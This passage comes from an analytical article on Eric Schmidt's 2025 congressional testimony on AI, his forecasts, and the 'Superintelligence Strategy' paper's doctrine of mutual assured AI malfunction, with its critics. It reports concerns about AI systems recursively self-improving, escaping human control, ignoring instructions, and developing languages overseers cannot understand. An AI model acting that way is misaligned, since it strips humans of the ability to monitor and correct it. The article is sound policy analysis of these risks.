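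Schmidt mostly described an exchange of information, which would not oblige a company to test, delay or change a model. He was more willing to support regulation in other areas. He called for mandatory high standards of cybersecurity in the energy sector, and for possible AI rules "focused on liability in extreme cases". At the hearing he supported a bill against sexual deepfakes and recommended raising the age in the children's online privacy law from 13 to 16.

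Turk wanted the government to require testing before a company released a model. Government specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would check whether the model could help terrorists build such weapons. He said that companies have a profit motive and that they do not, and should not, employ nuclear weapons experts. He added that a model is very hard to take back once it is released.

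This is a stronger argument than Schmidt's assurance about good intentions. A company that tries hard can still miss a danger that only people with access to weapons secrets would recognise. Schmidt's classified institute could employ such people, but his plan would not require companies to wait for their verdict. Turk's spoken proposal also had a gap, since he did not say who could block a model that failed. In his remarks on Europe, Schmidt worried that overregulation slows growth. Turk answered that the vetting had to be efficient.

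In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which makes voluntary agreements with companies and assesses foreign models. This role is much closer to Schmidt's idea than to Turk's, although the center's mandate was for unclassified evaluations.

The two men also differed over who should pay for the new power supply. Turk warned that repealing two clean-energy tax credits would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year, and more than $400 in six states. He had helped run the programmes he was defending, and his figure came from Energy Innovation, a think tank that favours clean energy. He also cited a separate estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group of $111 to $184 by 2030, for a somewhat different set of repeals. Ocasio-Cortez asked whether a utility that built a substation for a data centre would pass the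 cost to its customers, and Turk agreed that household bills would rise.

Answering Greg Landsman of Ohio on prices, Schmidt said "I want more supply" and argued that Congress should encourage competition and not set prices. More supply tends to lower the price of electricity, but it does not determine who pays for substations. Schmidt's own experience suggested that the company building a data centre could pay. He told Troy Balderson, another Ohio member, that Google had built its own substations for its data centre in the state.

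### Chinese models and talks with China

Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, asked how to protect Americans from Chinese AI models, whose developers might have misused American services to train them. Schmidt said the problem was worse than that because Chinese developers gave their models away, so the models spread easily and were very hard to regulate. He expected Congress to end up regulating American companies fairly heavily, though he was "not calling for it", but he said American rules would not reach the Chinese models.

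Chinese companies also seemed to be using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Schmidt said there was "lots of evidence" of this, then added that "we don't really know". The industry had found no way to stop it. He called for "more offense, not more defense", meaning that America should keep investing to stay ahead. But a better American model also provides better answers to copy, so investment alone does not solve the problem. In his written testimony, he added that the West should develop strong open-source AI with safeguards.

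The written testimony is also more conciliatory toward China. In it, Schmidt called dialogue with China "crucial" and wanted channels for shared dangers such as AI-enabled bioterrorism and accidental escalation. He never mentioned this at the hearing, so members who relied on his spoken testimony heard him describe China almost entirely as an opponent. In 2023, he had discussed China only in his spoken statement.

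### His forecasts by late 2026

Schmidt was right that people underestimated AI in mathematics, and if anything he was too cautious. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's Claude model that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and is far beyond what anyone expects a graduate student to solve.

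Schmidt's forecast about programmers has only partly come true. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The 10-gigawatt data centre remains a plan. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the largest operating site in September 2026 as having 946 megawatts of power for its computers, less than a tenth of that size. This does not contradict Schmidt, who said only that people were planning such centres, but reaching his figures for 2030 would require a lot of building in the remaining years.

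China stayed close, as he had said, but did not pull ahead. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Schmidt's warning about a six-month lead implies that the leaders would accelerate out of reach if progress became nearly vertical, but so far they have not.

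He had also told Weber, correctly, that China did not have America's power problem, but ample electricity has not given China more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Chips were China's scarce input, which supports the case for the export restrictions that Schmidt praised in one sentence of his opening statement more than the case for the energy programme that took up most of it.

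## Superintelligence Strategy and Schmidt's other statements on AI risk

Five weeks before Schmidt warned the House about a Chinese lead in AI, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that any country trying to seize dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, if necessary by striking its data centres. Schmidt did not mention this at the hearing, although Wang was also a witness.

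The first-named author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group that announced the paper in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Schmidt put his name to the whole argument, but outsiders cannot tell which parts he wrote or would have put differently. Hendrycks has since done most of the work of defending the paper.

### The three parts

The first part of the strategy, deterrence, is about rival states. The second, nonproliferation, is about terrorists and other rogue actors. Superintelligence Strategy calls on governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, to protect the trained parameters of the most capable models from theft, and to make developers build in safeguards against helping with weapons. The third part, competitiveness, covers drones, American chip factories that would reduce dependence on Taiwan, and easier immigration for AI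 scientists. Schmidt asked the House for much of what the paper proposes on competitiveness and a little of what it proposes on nonproliferation.

The paper's deterrence argument starts from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A developer could run thousands of copies of an artificial researcher day and night. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a small lead could become an overwhelming one. The leading country might then find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. It might also lose control of its own system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

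The authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They describe a ladder of sabotage:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the training data, the model or the training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling systems of data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
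5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Superintelligence Strategy says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and its list of questions and answers denies that it advocates them, but it does recommend that states prepare for them. States would develop the means of sabotage, tell each other what would provoke it, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

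*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same reasoning to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024. The paper argues that such a project could work only if China did nothing while America built a decisive weapon, and that China would more likely retaliate or sabotage it. In 2023 Schmidt had given the House a different reason for rejecting a Manhattan Project, that the knowledge was spreading too fast to contain. The paper also rejects a moratorium on AI development, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

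### An illustration with invented numbers

A rival has reason to sabotage a project when the chance that the sabotage succeeds, multiplied by the loss it would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting plus the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose the chance of success is 60%, the loss avoided is 100 units, the cost of acting is 10 and the expected cost of retaliation is 20. The units are arbitrary. Each row after the first changes one of these numbers.

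| Case | Expected benefit | Total cost | Sabotage pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Hidden project: chance of success falls to 20% | 20 | 30 | No |
| Dispersed project: cost of acting rises to 45 | 60 | 65 | No |
| Project hard to judge: only a 40% chance that it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 40 | 24 | 30 | No |
| Sabotage only delays the project: it avoids a quarter of the loss | 15 | 30 | No |
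| Heavier retaliation: its cost rises to 60 | 60 | 70 | No |

Sabotage can still be worthwhile under uncertainty. If the loss in the hard-to-judge case is 200 units instead of 100, the expected benefit of sabotage is 48, which justifies it even though the project is more likely harmless than dangerous. Superintelligence Strategy treats the possible loss as close to total, so a government that accepted this view might attack on weak evidence.

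### Objections and replies

Critics have disputed nearly every part of this calculation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and its victim can reliably hit back, they wrote, whereas AI progress is gradual and partly invisible, and nobody knows whether sabotage would work. They also pointed out that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

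*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, models part of the contrast between a nuclear standoff and an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize reaches V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the attacker's loss from the attempt itself. If D is 100 and I is 5, a 50% chance of success requires a prize of 110, and a 10% chance requires a prize of 950, so secure arsenals deter first strikes. In the model's AI race, the winner becomes so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate.

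In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) responded to the comparison with nuclear deterrence by arguing that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. Rivals instead disrupt an AI project before it is finished, which Hendrycks and Khoja compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the point about second strikes, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, while the United States and China both do. MAIM also works only if rivals notice the project in time to disrupt it.

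In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that states would detect a rival's bid for superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to observe. DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Arnold imagined Washington seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. Washington could also miss a new design that did lead to superintelligence. The spying needed to tell the two apart might itself provoke a crisis, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

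Hendrycks has suggested treating thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late and is too unclear. It said that AI takes over research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and that a government would need inspections to know whether the line had been crossed but would have to threaten an attack to get them. MIRI preferred to draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor.

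Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. The comparison is weak because a blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas automation is gradual and harder to notice. They also estimated that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough to interrupt it. Few of the projections behind that estimate rest on direct evidence, since nobody has run a full recursion.

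The hardest objection to answer is that sabotage may only delay a rival's project. MIRI noted that a developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its analyst had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, added that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed. In the illustration, a builder still has a 40% chance of finishing if it carries on, and none if it gives up. The threat of sabotage deters only if the attacker also promises wider punishment, which makes war more likely.

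Hendrycks and Khoja did not believe that a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argued, the threat would still help, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This fallback is more modest than their main claim, which is still that states "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether", in the words of *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed promoting the strategy. Schmidt did not sign the reply, so it is not evidence of how he would answer the critics. The reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, although it had also published Arnold's critique.

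Later proposals from RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the threat of sabotage not credible and proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country resilient enough that a rival reaching AGI first would not be decisive. If that is possible, the loss in the illustration is smaller, and there is less reason to attack.

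### What has happened since

Events have supported the critics' view of red lines. *Bivši šef Google* (2026), an article on the Bosnian news site Dnevnik.ba, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged by September 2026 that AI was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which existing systems speed up the creation of stronger ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also says that the early stages have arguably arrived. Hendrycks draws the line at *fully* autonomous research, so the industry could come very close to it without formally crossing it.

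The evidence on sabotage itself is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and in October 2026 Schmidt still estimated that China was about six months behind. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article said that states have less reason to attack while the gap between them stays small. An absence of attacks would therefore be consistent with both MAIM and the critics' view that states will never carry out such threats.

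On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei's stated reason was safety rather than the threat of a Chinese attack, and he said that fully addressing the risks required more prudence.

### Schmidt on misuse, control and the off switch

Schmidt's first book on AI, *The Age of AI* (2021), written with Kissinger and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, is mostly about how AI changes knowledge and security. It urges rival powers to discuss limits on AI weapons. It also urges nuclear states to review their command systems and find ways to give leaders more time in a crisis. This last proposal is relevant to the millisecond war that Schmidt described to the House in 2023.

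Schmidt became more specific after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China". A month later, at a Wall Street Journal conference in London, he said AI posed an existential risk, which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He expected AI systems to find unknown software flaws and discover new kinds of biology reasonably soon, and wanted governments to be ready to keep these systems from "evil people". Less than three months earlier, at the House hearing, he had dismissed the *Terminator* films, which are about machines acting on their own. His London warning was compatible with that because it concerned people misusing AI.

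That November, he also told an Axios conference that the danger would come when a computer could make its own decisions and get access to weapons, perhaps within two to four years. He said the world had taken 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a nuclear test ban, and "we don't have that kind of time today."

Schmidt's best-known remark on control is usually quoted without its date. In September 2026 Dnevnik.ba, drawing on the Times of India, reported his advice to switch off AI agents that develop a language people cannot understand. The article placed this beside Amodei's call for a slowdown, so a reader could take it for a comment on that month's events. The remark closely matches a May 2024 interview with Noema magazine, including the thousand-step "recipes" for solving scientific problems. In Noema's edited text, pulling the plug is phrased as a question. Schmidt also predicted in the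 interview that the most powerful computers would end up on military bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns.

*Genesis* followed in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. It asks whether people should adapt themselves to AI or make AI more like people, and discusses how machines might absorb unwritten human norms. Books go through many drafts, so its claims are probably carefully considered. But Kissinger had written about AI and human dignity for years, and the more philosophical passages may reflect his views more than Schmidt's. Statements in interviews are in Schmidt's own words, but he may not have thought them through.

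That December he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it." In April 2025, at an SCSP event, he said computers were already improving themselves and learning to plan, and "don't have to listen to us anymore". Over about a year he had given two triggers for switching off a system, unintelligible language and self-improvement, neither of which is easy to measure. He also had no good answer to who would switch a system off, since a company or country that did so would give up its lead.

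Schmidt continued to warn about the misuse of AI. In February 2025 he told the BBC that he feared a "Bin Laden scenario", in which a terrorist or a hostile state used AI for a biological attack. That October, at a conference in London, he warned that hackers could strip the safeguards from both open and closed models. He made these statements independently of the paper, and they express the same concern as its second part, so that part almost certainly reflects his own view. He also seems more worried in them than in his request to Congress for "light touch" regulation of the same dangers.

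His reported remarks in late 2026 were calmer. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his October interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, reports that he forecast AGI in five to ten years and described bots that manipulate people on social media as a danger to democracy. In November he told Axios that "we talk about all the negatives" and that the industry was terrible at marketing AI's benefits, according to TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits*.

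Schmidt's position on the 2026 calls for a slowdown is unclear. The Times of Israel named Altman and Musk as supporters but not Schmidt. His opposition to the 2023 pause and the paper's case against a moratorium suggest that he would be sceptical, but Amodei asked companies only to slow down, not to stop. Schmidt also reportedly owned about 1% of Anthropic, so he would have had a financial interest in whether AI companies slowed down.

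Wang has been more explicit. On 22 November 2026, when he was Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he also criticised people in the industry who treated superintelligence as inevitable. Wang's statements extend the paper's warning about recursion, but they are not evidence of Schmidt's beliefs.

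### Racing and deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* appears to contradict what Schmidt told Congress. At the April 2025 hearing, he argued that America had to reach superintelligence before China because even a six-month lead might be impossible to close. The paper argues that a rival would use force to prevent such a lead. If China reasons as the paper expects, an American sprint would provoke sabotage or war, and the 10-gigawatt data centres Schmidt described would be the targets. The paper's conclusion turns away from "winning the race to superintelligence". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accordingly classes MAIM as an alternative to racing, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects became hard to sabotage without missiles.

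On a more charitable reading, Schmidt wanted America to be strong in AI without making a sudden bid for total dominance. The paper's third part calls for competitiveness, and a country can build power plants, chip factories and better models without handing its research over to machines. Large data centres even suit MAIM, because they are easy to see and hard to protect. The TIME op-ed openly presented MAIM as a way both to "maintain strategic advantage" and to restrain rivals. In August 2025 Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI and that America risked falling behind China in putting existing AI to use, an argument unlikely to come from someone who wanted an all-out race to superintelligence.

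The charitable reading fits what Schmidt asked Congress to do, since hardly any of his requests required a bid for dominance. But it doesn't fit the reason he gave, because he used the prospect of an uncatchable lead to justify building quickly and left out the warning in "Superintelligence Strategy" about how a rival would respond to that prospect.

Schmidt still held this view. At the TED conference in Vancouver that same month, he described how a country falling behind might steal its rival's code, then tamper with its models and finally bomb its data centres. He said that people in nuclear-armed states were already discussing such things. This is the best evidence that MAIM was his own view as well as Hendrycks's. He also gave the TED audience a fuller account of the danger than he gave the committee he was asking to fund the race.
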